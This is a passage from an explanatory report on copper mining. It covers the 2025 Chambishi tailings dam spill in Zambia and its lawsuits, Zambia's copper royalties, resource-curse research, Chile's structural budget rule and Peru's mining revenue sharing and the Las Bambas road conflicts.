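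Mining ore that is 1 per cent copper leaves about 99 tonnes of tailings for each tonne of copper, so producing the copper for one megawatt of data centre capacity leaves roughly 3,500 tonnes. Sino-Metals treats its tailings with sulphuric acid to extract some of the remaining copper, which makes the final waste strongly acidic.

Companies usually store tailings behind an earth wall, which they raise in stages as the mud gets deeper. The wall can fail if water flows over the top and cuts through it, or seeps through it and washes out grains until a channel forms. It can also slide, because wet tailings sometimes lose their strength and flow like a liquid. Operators therefore need to keep the water behind the wall low and the wall well drained.

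Higher output makes waste dams harder to keep safe. The failed dam at Chambishi covered about 460,000 square metres. A million cubic metres of waste a year would raise the level in a dam that size by 2.2 metres a year, and two million would raise it by 4.3 metres, leaving less time for each layer to drain. Managers may also put off repairs when copper prices are high, because stopping the plant would lose more revenue.

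Michael Davies and Todd Martin found some evidence in *Mining Market Cycles and Tailings Dam Incidents* (2009) that dam failures tended to cluster two to three years after metal prices peaked. Hasty construction during a boom or cost-cutting in the slump that follows could explain this. Records of dam failures are patchy, so the pattern is only suggestive.

It is unclear whether a boom caused the tailings failure at Sino-Metals. The company expanded in 2017 by developing a mine meant to yield 10,000 tonnes of copper a year, according to Daily Maverick's *Chambishi tailings failure a canary in Zambia’s Copperbelt* (2025). But GPS Daily's *Zambian farmers sue Chinese mining firms over toxic spill* reports that it produced only 5,754 tonnes in 2024. That is less than 1 per cent of Zambia's output, so even a very small producer can cause a national disaster.

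### How much escaped

The dam failed on 18 February 2025. Tailings poured through an older waste dam and two wetlands, where much of the solids settled. Acidic liquid continued down the Chambishi Stream and the Mwambashi River into the Kafue, one of Zambia's most important rivers.

The government and the company said 50,000 tonnes had escaped. Drizit, a South African clean-up company that Sino-Metals hired to assess the damage, put the figure at 1.5 million tonnes. African Mining Market's *Zambia mine disaster may be significantly worse than reported* says the larger amount would fill more than 400 Olympic pools, which hold about a million cubic metres. The dam's dimensions allow a rough check on both figures.

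| | Official estimate | Drizit's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volume released | 50,000 cubic metres | About 1 million cubic metres |
| Share of the dam's capacity | 0.7% | 14% |
| Average fall in level across the dam | 11 cm | 2.2 metres |

The official estimate looks low. Satellite images show that all of the facility's ponds were involved, according to Dialogue Earth's *The communities paying the price for Zambia’s toxic mining disaster*, and an average fall of 11 centimetres seems small for a collapse on that scale. Chilongo and colleagues repeat the official figure, but they took it from the regulator's tender document rather than measuring it.

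Drizit's estimate could be too high. The older dam and one of the wetlands held tailings from earlier mining, and Drizit could have counted some of these as new. The two estimates may also measure different things if the official one leaves out solids that settled close to the dam. Sino-Metals rejected Drizit's methods and ended its contract the day before the final report was due. Drizit has since started legal proceedings against the company.

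### Damage to the river and farms

Government agencies measured a pH as low as 1.91 in the affected waterways, according to the Southern Africa Litigation Centre's *Landmark human rights and environmental case trial on 10 December 2025* (2025). That is more than 100,000 times as acidic as neutral water. Fish died almost at once, and one witness quoted in Daily Maverick's *Massive environmental disaster unfolding as poison from Chinese mine flows* (2025) said the river had died "overnight". Kitwe, a city of more than 660,000 people, lost its water supply for several days. The authorities dumped hundreds of tonnes of lime into the rivers to neutralise the acid.

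Chilongo and colleagues sampled water at 512 places about eight months later. Acidity and most other indicators had largely returned to their earlier ranges, and the water contained no detectable arsenic, cadmium or lead. But several mines had been polluting these rivers for decades, so a return to earlier levels doesn't mean the water was clean.

The land recovered less. About 5.35 square kilometres of soil still had raised levels of metals, and mud in the upper Chambishi Stream contained up to 1,240 milligrams of copper per kilogram. Lime makes water less acidic partly by turning dissolved metals into solids, which sink to the riverbed, where floods can stir them up again. The government's spokesperson was probably right that pH had returned to normal, but a normal pH doesn't show that the metals are gone from the mud.

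The American embassy was much more worried, and on 6 August 2025 it ordered its staff out of Kitwe and Chambishi, according to Syachalinga's *Understanding the impact of Zambia's toxic spill on local communities* (2025). The Zambian government dismissed such warnings. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zambia residents sue China Nonferrous Mining over tailings spill* reports residents' allegations that they have had rashes and breathing problems and have coughed up blood. No court has yet tested these claims.

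Farmers' losses are easier to see. Martha Matambo told Dialogue Earth that she used to earn 5,000 kwacha ($208) a week from vegetables watered by the Mwambashi. Seven months after the spill her fields were bare, and her family of at least ten lived on her husband's wage of 1,000 kwacha a month.

### Compensation and lawsuits

The government suspended Sino-Metals' operations and ordered it to supply food and water. It also told the company to pay interim compensation to 454 farmers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Zambia Chinese investments in focus as government pursues global copper production*. By early September 2025 the company had paid 14 million kwacha, or $592,000. Split equally among those farmers, that would be $1,300 each. Matambo, who was not on the compensation list, used to earn that much in about six weeks.

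Actual payments ranged from $17 to $2,000, Inside Climate News reports, and villagers signed away their right to sue in return. *Zambia’s toxic spill* (Syachalinga, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some had to promise "never to talk about the spill" and learned the amount only after signing. Some signed in front of police. Syachalinga works for Leigh Day, a law firm that sues mining companies but doesn't represent anyone in this case. He argues that English common law could let a court cancel such agreements, and Zambian judges may consider English precedents.

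In September 2025, 176 residents filed a constitutional petition against Sino-Metals, seeking $80 billion, clean water, medical monitoring and a supervised clean-up. The $80 billion is about $450 million per petitioner, so it is a poor guide to what they might receive. About 50 other farmers filed a separate claim for $220 million, according to AFP's *Dozens more Zambian farmers sue over toxic mining spill* (2025).

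The High Court refused to dismiss the petition in November 2025, and Sino-Metals appealed in April 2026. The company argues that Zambia's Bill of Rights binds only the state, and that the 27 petitioners who signed settlements must go to arbitration. The petitioners reply that the constitution binds "all persons", including companies, and that those 27 signed under duress, according to *Mining company takes Zambia pollution case to Supreme Court* (2026) by the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, which supports the petitioners.

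On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court said that the government must join the case before it would hear the appeal. The requirement may be sensible given the public interest, but it means more delay for people who lost their crops in early 2025.

### Incomes and health near mines

One spill can't show whether mining makes people better or worse off overall. In *Spill-Overs of a Resource Boom* (2014), Alexander Lippert found that during Zambia's copper boom of the 2000s, when copper output in a constituency rose by 10 per cent, household spending there rose by about 2 per cent. Families without a mining job gained too, probably because miners and mining companies spent money locally.

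If that relationship held for a rise from 800,000 to 3 million tonnes, household spending in mining areas would grow by about 30 per cent. This extrapolation is very optimistic, because new mines use more machinery and fewer workers per tonne. Still, the gains Lippert measured were real, and closing mines would put them at risk.

Jan von der Goltz and Prabhat Barnwal examined about 800 mines in 44 developing countries in *Mines* (2019). Households within about five kilometres of a mine were 0.3 standard deviations wealthier on an index of possessions. But anaemia among women there was 10 percentage points more common, and stunted growth among young children 5 points more common. Lead can cause both, and the increases occurred near the kinds of mine expected to cause lead pollution. The harm may therefore be smaller near copper mines whose ore contains little lead.

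Kabwe, north of Lusaka, shows how long mine waste can remain dangerous if nobody removes it after the company leaves. Its mine, which produced lead and zinc rather than copper, closed in 1994. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that more than 76,000 people lived in contaminated townships, and that about half of the children in those areas had enough lead in their blood to need treatment.

Copper smelters burn sulphur out of the ore, which produces sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs and can trigger asthma attacks. People in the town of Mufulira complained about the gas for decades. In 2014 the Mopani company finished upgrading its smelter there to capture more than 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide and turn it into sulphuric acid, which mines can use or sell.

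Evidence that pollution has reduced fish stocks is weaker. *The AI boom is built on the backs of the world's poorest* (Nunbogu and Madani, 2026) links polluted rivers in Zambia and Congo to falling fish stocks but gives no figures for Zambia. Chilongo and colleagues found that overfishing also threatens the Kafue's fish, so pollution probably explains only part of the decline.

### How Zambia taxes copper

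Zambia sold its state mines around 2000, when copper was cheap and the mines were losing money. To attract buyers, it promised many of them a royalty of only 0.6 per cent and years of stable taxes. Copper prices then soared, but the treasury received very little, which made the deals politically hard to defend.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Royalty raised to 3%, plus a windfall tax when prices are high |
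| 2009 | Windfall tax abolished after prices crash |
| 2012 | Royalty raised to 6% |
| 2015 | Royalty on open-pit mines raised to 20%, then cut to 9% within months |
| 2016 | Royalty of 4–6%, depending on the price |
| 2019 | Royalty of 5.5–10%, which companies can't deduct from taxable profit |
| 2022 | Companies can deduct the royalty again |
| 2023 | Each rate applies only to the part of the price within its band |

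Governments raised taxes when prices were high or money was short, and backed down when companies threatened to close mines or cancel investment. Each reversal gave the next investor a reason to demand better terms.

Under the 2019 rules, when copper rose from just below $9,000 a tonne to just above it, the royalty rate on the whole price jumped from 8.5 to 10 per cent. A company could therefore owe about $135 a tonne more in royalties because the price had gone up by a dollar. The 2023 change removed this jump, and the royalty now rises smoothly. The table shows what happens when copper goes up by 10 per cent from $13,000 a tonne.

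| Part of the price | Rate | Royalty at $13,000 | Royalty at $14,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $4,000 | 4% | $160 | $160 |
| Next $1,000 | 6.5% | $65 | $65 |
| Next $2,000 | 8.5% | $170 | $170 |
| The rest | 10% | $600 | $730 |
| Total per tonne | | $995 | $1,125 |

At $130 a tonne on 800,000 tonnes a year, the treasury would gain $104 million a year, or about $5 for each of Zambia's 20 million people. The 5 per cent price rise in the earlier AI example would bring in half as much.

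Mines also pay a 30 per cent tax on profits. If their costs stayed the same, that could add as much as $281 million, but past losses and new investment reduce what many companies owe. Companies can also hide profits more easily than the amount of copper they produce. In 2020 Zambia's Supreme Court upheld a tax bill of about $13 million against Mopani for selling copper too cheaply to its parent group, Glencore. The royalty is harder to avoid in this way because Zambia bases it on the world price.

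### Three million tonnes a year

Zambia would have to increase copper output by about 25 per cent every year to get from 800,000 tonnes in 2025 to 3 million in 2031. A new copper mine takes an average of 17 years to develop, so most of the growth would have to come from existing mines and projects already well advanced.

Zambia's target of 3 million tonnes of copper a year looks very ambitious. In September 2026 its state mining investor accused the Abu Dhabi-backed company that controls Mopani Copper Mines of missing its financial and operating commitments, according to Miningmx's *Zambia’s ZCCM-IH accuses Abu Dhabi IRH of Mopani breaches* (2026). But even half of the planned increase would produce much more waste. At a grade of 1 per cent, meeting the full target would leave about 300 million tonnes of tailings a year, compared with 80 million now.

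Another company, KCM, is spending $500 million to leach copper from old tailings at Chingola, as Edstrom (2026) reports in *Tailings Reprocessing To Contribute To Zambia Copper Growth*. This could be cleaner than digging a new pit, and it might remove some old waste from unsafe places. But leaching with acid would leave acidic tailings like those at Chambishi, so the new dam's safety is very important.

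The regulator, the Zambia Environmental Management Agency (ZEMA), was struggling before this expansion. Chilongo and colleagues conclude that Zambia had adequate laws but enforced them weakly, and they recommend more staff, laboratories and monitoring equipment. A clean-up fund that mining companies pay into has existed since the 1990s, but the assessment describes it as underfunded and not very transparent. Ten months after the spill, ZEMA still had no measured estimate of how much had escaped.

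By 2031, ZEMA would need nearly four times its present capacity to inspect dams just to keep up with the tonnage. Money need not be the obstacle, since one per cent of copper royalties, at a copper price of $13,000 a tonne, would give it about $8 million a year. Political will may be harder to find, because the government that has to close dangerous mines also wants their copper. In September 2025, while Sino-Metals' victims were waiting for compensation, President Hakainde Hichilema announced a $500 million expansion of another Chambishi mine owned by the same Chinese group.

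Zambia also faces pressure from abroad. A leaked US State Department memo from March 2026 proposed withholding HIV aid until Zambia gave the United States preferred access to its minerals, according to a think-tank report described by Inside Climate News.

### Which protections worked

The smelter upgrade at Mufulira is the clearest success, because it cut a measurable pollutant at its source. Lenders played some part. The European Investment Bank lent Mopani €48 million in 2005 to modernise the smelter, although residents waited until 2014 for the work to be finished. A lender has the most influence before it pays out a loan and little after the company repays it.

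Safety standards for tailings dams are promising but voluntary. A tailings dam collapse at Brumadinho in Brazil killed 270 people in 2019, and the following year the industry, investors and the UN environment programme agreed on a global standard. It requires independent reviews and makes a named executive responsible for each dam's safety. Members of the main international mining association have committed to it, but they represent only a third of the industry, and Sino-Metals' parent company was not a member when the Zambian dam failed.

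Inspections have mostly led to action after the damage was done. Zambia shut down several other mining companies in 2025 for environmental violations, which may make managers more careful, but it would have been far more useful for an inspector to stop Sino-Metals from filling an unsafe dam. To make such early action possible, Chilongo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of pond levels and automatic shutdowns.

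Foreign courts have helped some victims get money. A group of 1,826 villagers from near Chingola sued KCM and its British parent, Vedanta, in London, saying that KCM's Nchanga mine had poisoned their water and land. Vedanta argued that the case belonged in Zambia, but in 2019 the UK Supreme Court let it go ahead in England. The judges held that a parent company may owe a duty of care to people near its subsidiary's mine if it takes a real part in running or supervising the mine. Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and said it enforced them. The judges also found a real risk that the villagers couldn't get justice in Zambia, because they couldn't afford lawyers able to handle such a large case.

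This fear was reasonable, given an earlier Zambian case about pollution from KCM in 2006. The High Court awarded damages to about 2,000 people, but in 2015 the Supreme Court limited the award to the 12 with medical evidence.

Vedanta settled with 2,571 claimants in 2021, more than five years after they sued, and did not admit liability. The amount is secret, so the public cannot tell whether it covered the claimants' losses. The ruling gives parent companies a reason to supervise their mines less closely, since close supervision makes them easier to sue.

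It offers little to the farmers at Chambishi, because Sino-Metals' main owner is a Chinese state company with no British parent. If Chinese companies produce much of Zambia's new copper, most people living near those mines will have to rely on Zambian inspectors and courts.

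## Copper wealth in Chile and Peru

Zambia's inspectors failed to prevent the Chambishi spill, and its courts have been slow to help the victims. Chile and Peru, which together mine about a third of the world's copper, give some idea of what a boom does where the state is stronger. Chile has a rule for saving part of its copper income, while Peru returns much of its mining tax to the regions with the mines.

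### Does mineral wealth slow growth?

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1997) provides the best-known estimates of the resource curse. It compares countries' raw-material exports in 1970 with their growth over the next 20 years. Countries whose exports were larger by 16 per cent of GDP grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly. The paper's smallest estimate was 0.6 points. With growth lower by those amounts, a country that would otherwise have grown by 2 per cent a year would be between 11 and 26 per cent poorer after 20 years.

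Sachs and Warner thought institutions explained little of this. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik used the same data and disagreed in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006). In their theory, entrepreneurs can either run a business or try to grab some of the mineral money, for instance through bribes. Where the law is weak, more of them choose grabbing as copper income rises. Each one who stops producing also leaves other firms with fewer customers, so the country can end up poorer than it would have been without the extra copper. Where grabbing pays little, the extra copper adds to national income.

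To test this, they scored 87 countries from 0 to 1 on the rule of law, corruption and similar measures, and let the effect of raw-material exports depend on the score:

*change in yearly growth, in percentage points* = (−14.34 + 15.40 × score) × *rise in exports as a share of national income*

The first number is the harm where institutions are worst, and the second is how much that harm shrinks as institutions improve. They cancel out at an institutional score of 0.93, which only 15 countries reached. But when Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, the numbers became −17.71 and 29.43, which cancel out at about 0.60. The table applies both versions to an increase worth 10 per cent of national income.

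| Country | Score | Effect on yearly growth, all raw materials | Effect on yearly growth, minerals only | Actual yearly growth per person, 1965–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.63 | −0.5 points | +0.1 | 1.1% |
| Zambia | 0.41 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.9% |
| Peru | 0.32 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.6% |
| Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo | 0.30 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2% |

Chile does best, but these figures are less reliable than they look. Chile barely passes the threshold for minerals, and every country scoring above 0.93 was rich. When Mehlum and colleagues left out Africa, the offsetting effect of institutions was no longer statistically significant. Botswana, their favourite success story, had raw-material exports of only 5 per cent of national income in the data, which date from 1970, before its diamond boom.

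Slow growth could also make a country dependent on minerals. Suppose two countries each export $1,000 of copper per person. Farms and factories produce another $9,000 per person in the first country, but only $1,000 in the second, where war has reduced their output. Copper is then 10 per cent of the first economy and 50 per cent of the second, although both export the same amount per person.

Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, therefore separated a country's dependence on minerals from the amount it has. They found that dependence didn't affect growth and that having more minerals raised it, so the curse might be a "red herring". Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010), in *The Pungent Smell of “Red Herrings”*, then found errors in that work, including GDP figures that hadn't been adjusted for inflation. After correcting the errors, they found neither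 a curse nor a blessing overall. But mineral exports made unstable economies more volatile, which indirectly hurt their growth.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised similar doubts about the political harms of resource wealth. They followed countries back to 1800 and found no sign that it kept dictators in power. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed their data and agreed about the years before the 1970s, but found that after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They attribute this to the nationalisations of the 1970s, which gave governments the profits that foreign oil companies used to keep. This finding about oil is weak evidence about copper. Chile took over its large copper mines in 1971 and still returned to democracy in 1990, after 17 years of dictatorship.

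Reviews of the growth studies give little support to a universal resource curse. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2015) collected 402 estimates, of which about 40 per cent were negative, 40 per cent showed no clear effect and 20 per cent were positive. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2017) found a mild curse only in developing countries, and it disappeared where institutions were best. *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials* (Viguié, 2026) examined minerals that the EU classes as critical and found no robust effect on growth between 1970 and 2019.

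It now seems settled that minerals don't make slow growth inevitable for a country. Institutions probably affect the outcome, but nobody has shown how good they have to be or which ones matter most.

### Chile's budget rule

If price swings cause much of the harm, a government can protect itself by spending as though the price were steady. Chile has tried this since 2001. Each year a panel of outside experts forecasts the average copper price over the next ten years. The finance ministry works out what the government would earn at that reference price and plans its spending from that figure. The budget balance calculated this way is called the "structural" balance.

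Chile's reference price for copper rose from $4.38 a pound for the 2026 budget to $5.37 for 2027, according to CNN Chile's *Presupuesto 2027*. Experts quoted in Alonso's *Cobre, “el salvavidas” de Jorge Quiroz* (2026) said this added about $2 billion to the income on which the government can base its spending. That is roughly $20 million for each one-cent increase in the price.

| Market price per pound | Compared with $5.37 | Effect on the budget |
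|---|---|---|
| $5.90 (about $13,000 a tonne) | 53 cents higher | About $1.1 billion to save, or to reduce borrowing |
| $5.37 | The same | None |
| $4.80 | 57 cents lower | About $1.1 billion to withdraw from savings or borrow, with no need to cut spending |

If AI demand raised a $13,000 copper price by 5 per cent, as in the earlier example, Chile's government would gain about $600 million a year. Under the rule, it would save the money if the experts thought the AI boom would pass. If they thought it would last, they would raise the reference price and the government could spend the money.

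It worked very well in the boom of the 2000s. In 2006 copper averaged about $3 a pound, three times the reference price, and the government ran budget surpluses of more than 7 per cent of GDP that year and the next. By the end of 2007 its gross debt was only about 4 per cent of GDP. The government saved money in a Pension Reserve Fund, for future state pensions, and an Economic and Social Stabilisation Fund, for bad years.

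The stabilisation fund held about $20 billion when copper prices crashed in late 2008. The government withdrew more than $9 billion in 2009, which let it raise spending during the recession. In *A Solution to Fiscal Procyclicality* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel gave much of the credit to the outside experts. He found that official budget forecasts in 33 countries tended to be too optimistic, particularly in booms, and that Chile had avoided this. Politics also mattered, since ministers kept saving while students and miners demanded more spending, and another government might have changed the rule.

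Later governments weakened the rule, mostly by changing its target. Chile aimed for a structural surplus of 1 per cent of GDP until 2007, but in recent years it has planned for deficits and sometimes exceeded them. The stabilisation fund fell from about $12 billion at the end of 2019 to $2.5 billion two years later, largely because of the pandemic. According to Alonso's *Hacienda proyecta que déficit fiscal estructural 2026 será menor a la meta* (2026), the finance ministry expects a structural deficit of 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2026 and public debt of 42.7 per cent of GDP at the end of that year. Cooperativa's *CFA* (2026) reports that Chile's independent fiscal council estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that debt will exceed its prudent limit within three years.

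Recent swings in the copper price have tested the rule again. It reached a record on 9 September 2026 and had fallen by more than 20 per cent by late November, according to Gestión's *Caída del cobre complica el ajuste fiscal de Chile* (2026). The experts had just raised the reference price by 23 per cent. They may still be right about the ten-year average, but a reference price that follows the market upwards lets the government spend more when it should be saving.

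Chile also takes more from private mines than it used to. Under a 2023 law, companies that sell more than 50,000 tonnes of copper a year pay 1 per cent of their copper sales, plus 8 to 26 per cent of their mining profit, at a rate that rises with their profit margin. The law caps their total tax burden at 46.5 per cent of operating profit. The government expected to raise about $1.35 billion a year and promised a third of it to regions and municipalities, including many without mines. The profit-based part lets Chile gain from high prices without pushing struggling mines to close, but the tax office has to be able to check the costs companies report.

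### Dry wells and smelter smoke

Saving copper revenue does not help people who lose their water to mining. Most of Chile's copper comes from the arid north, where mines have pumped groundwater that also feeds the springs and wetlands Indigenous people use for grazing and farming. In 2022 a state legal agency sued the companies behind two copper mines, Escondida and Zaldívar, and the lithium producer Albemarle. It accused them of lowering the water table near the Indigenous community of Peine, in the Atacama Desert, by more than their permits allowed. The companies agreed in 2024 to a settlement worth about $47 million.

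By then Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, had switched to desalinated seawater. The switch relieves the aquifer but can't quickly refill it. Pumping the water to a mine 3,000 metres up takes a lot of electricity, and desalination plants return salty waste to the sea. A smaller mine might not be able to afford the switch.

Aymara communities, another Indigenous people of the north, went to court over an extension of the Cerro Colorado copper mine, arguing that the authorities had approved it without properly considering its effect on their water. Chile's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 2021, and the mine's owner, BHP, halted production at the end of 2023. Many communities still complain that officials consult them late and treat approval as a formality. But communities can win in court against one of the world's largest mining companies, which the farmers at Chambishi have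 yet to do.

Chile took much longer to protect people who live near smelters. The state copper company, Codelco, ran a smelter at Ventanas, near the coastal towns of Quintero and Puchuncaví, where residents had complained about pollution for decades. In 2018 more than a thousand residents sought medical help after a series of toxic-air episodes. The authorities never firmly established the source, and the area also has oil, chemical and power plants. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the state had failed to protect residents. After another episode in 2022 the government decided to close the smelter, and Codelco shut it in May 2023, almost 60 years after it opened.

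The Chilean state owned the smelter, earned money from it and was responsible for regulating it. A government in that position has a reason to delay regulating it, even if it manages its budget well.

### Peru's mining money

Peru returns half of the income tax that mining companies pay to the regions where they operate, under a law known as the *canon minero*. Local governments are supposed to spend most of the money on public works such as roads, schools and water systems. If a mine pays $100 million in income tax, the $50 million is divided like this:

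| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality where the mine is | 10% | $5 million |
| Municipalities in the same province | 25% | $12.5 million |
| Municipalities in the same region | 40% | $20 million |
| Regional government, which passes a fifth of this to universities | 25% | $12.5 million |

A region with no mines gets nothing from this tax, however poor it is. A small town beside a mine can receive far more than its few engineers and accountants know how to spend. The payments also vary more than the copper price, because they depend on profit. If copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and costs $7,000 to produce, a 10 per cent fall in the price cuts profit by a third.

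People in mining districts seem to be better off on average. In *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (2013), Norman Loayza, Alfredo Mier y Teran and Jamele Rigolini found higher household spending and less poverty there than in similar districts without mines. But inequality was also higher, partly because mines attracted better-educated newcomers. The benefits also faded quickly with distance.

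The tax transfers may not explain much of the benefit. *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (2013), by Fernando Aragón and Juan Pablo Rud, found that when Yanacocha, a large Peruvian gold mine, bought 10 per cent more from local firms and workers, household incomes in the area rose by about 1.7 per cent. It found no similar benefit from the extra money that local governments received. This is only one mine, but it suggests that a company's local hiring and buying can help nearby households more than extra government revenue does.

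Some of the mining money has gone missing. Áncash, home to the huge Antamina copper and zinc mine, was for years among the regions that received the most of it. In 2014 police arrested its governor, César Álvarez, over an alleged network that paid off officials and journalists and spied on opponents. This scandal alone doesn't show that mining money causes corruption, since regions of Peru without mines have had corrupt officials too.

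Better evidence comes from Brazil, where federal payments to municipalities jump when the population passes certain thresholds. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo et al., 2013) compared towns just above and just below these thresholds and found that larger payments increased corruption and led to less-educated candidates for mayor. Peru's transfers could well have the same effect, because they also give mayors money that local voters didn't pay in tax.

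Sharing mining revenue has not prevented conflict either. In *Aggravating the Resource Curse* (2011), Javier Arellano-Yanguas found more social conflict in the Peruvian regions that received more of this revenue. He argued that the transfers gave people more to fight over, and that communities used protests to get a larger share. Part of this link could also reflect pollution and disputes over land, since larger mines may cause more damage as well as pay more tax.

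### The road from Las Bambas

Las Bambas, a mine in Peru's poor highland region of Apurímac, produces more than 300,000 tonnes of copper a year. The original plan was to send the crushed ore through a pipeline. After a Chinese-led group headed by the company MMG bought the mine in 2014, the owners used trucks instead. Hundreds of trucks a day began to pass villages on an unpaved road, covering homes and fields in dust. Villagers said nobody had properly consulted them about the change.

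Protesters were killed in clashes with police in 2015 and 2016. By early 2022, communities had blocked the road for more than 400 days in total, by the company's count. That April, people from Fuerabamba and Huancuire entered the site and stopped production for more than 50 days. Fuerabamba's residents had moved to a new town to make way for the mine, and said the company had broken its promises. The company said it had kept its agreements.

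Peru's tax law did little to ease tensions at first, because a new mine can deduct its construction costs before it owes much income tax. Villagers lived with the trucks for years before the largest payments arrived, and much of that money goes to places far from the road. If AI raised the copper price by $650 a tonne, 5 per cent of $13,000, Las Bambas would earn about $200 million more a year. It would pay perhaps $60 million of that in income tax, of which $30 million would go to Apurímac. The municipalities at the mine would get about $3 million of Apurímac's share. Villages farther along the road, in the neighbouring region of Cusco, would get nothing from this tax.

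A blockade, by contrast, gets attention immediately. At $13,000 a tonne, each day's output is worth more than $11 million, and the higher the copper price, the more anxious the company is to settle. The next village then learns from each settlement that blocking the road works.

High prices have also drawn in informal miners, who blocked the road for about two weeks in July 2025 to demand easier terms for legalising their work. Some of them dig for copper on land where Las Bambas holds the mining rights. Congress has repeatedly extended the temporary registration scheme that lets informal miners keep working, which avoids a confrontation but does not settle who may mine.

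### What Congo and Zambia could copy

Peru has done better than Chile on some measures. Its economy grew faster during the boom from 2002 to 2013, and its official poverty rate fell from nearly 60 per cent in 2004 to about 24 per cent in 2013. Its public debt, about a third of GDP, is now lower than Chile's, even though Peru missed its own deficit limits in 2023 and 2024 and its Congress has removed several presidents since 2020. Peru has kept a respected central bank and finance ministry through the turmoil. So particular institutions may matter more than a country's overall score, though a comparison of two countries can't prove this.

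A cautious reference price would be the easiest policy for Zambia to copy. If it planned its budget on $10,000 a tonne while copper sold for $13,000, its current royalty rates would bring in $995 a tonne instead of the budgeted $695. On 800,000 tonnes, the difference is $240 million a year. Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, so it would probably be wiser to pay off expensive loans than to build up a fund that earns less interest than the loans charge. Ministers would also have to let outsiders set and publish the reference price, because a president who appoints the experts could choose optimistic ones.

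Congo has already written parts of both models into law. Its 2018 mining code assigns half of royalties to the central government, a quarter to the province, 15 per cent to the local authority and 10 per cent to a fund for future generations. But the fund can only save money that reaches it, and the local share helps only if someone checks how the local authority spends it. Congo would therefore gain more from auditing the money than from changing the formula for dividing it.

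Either country could improve on Peru's system by basing the local share on royalties instead of profit, as Congo's code does, so that the money starts with the first shipments. It could also give more to villages along the haul roads and rivers, even across a regional border, and divide the rest by population and poverty. Chile's profit-based royalty would be riskier while the two countries' tax offices are weak.

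Zambia and Congo would find Chile's courts harder to copy. Chile's state lawyers could sue over the aquifer near Peine because permits limited how far the water could fall and somebody had measured it. Zambia and Congo could start by requiring mines to publish water levels and pollution readings that an outside laboratory can check. Villagers would then have evidence even before the courts improve.
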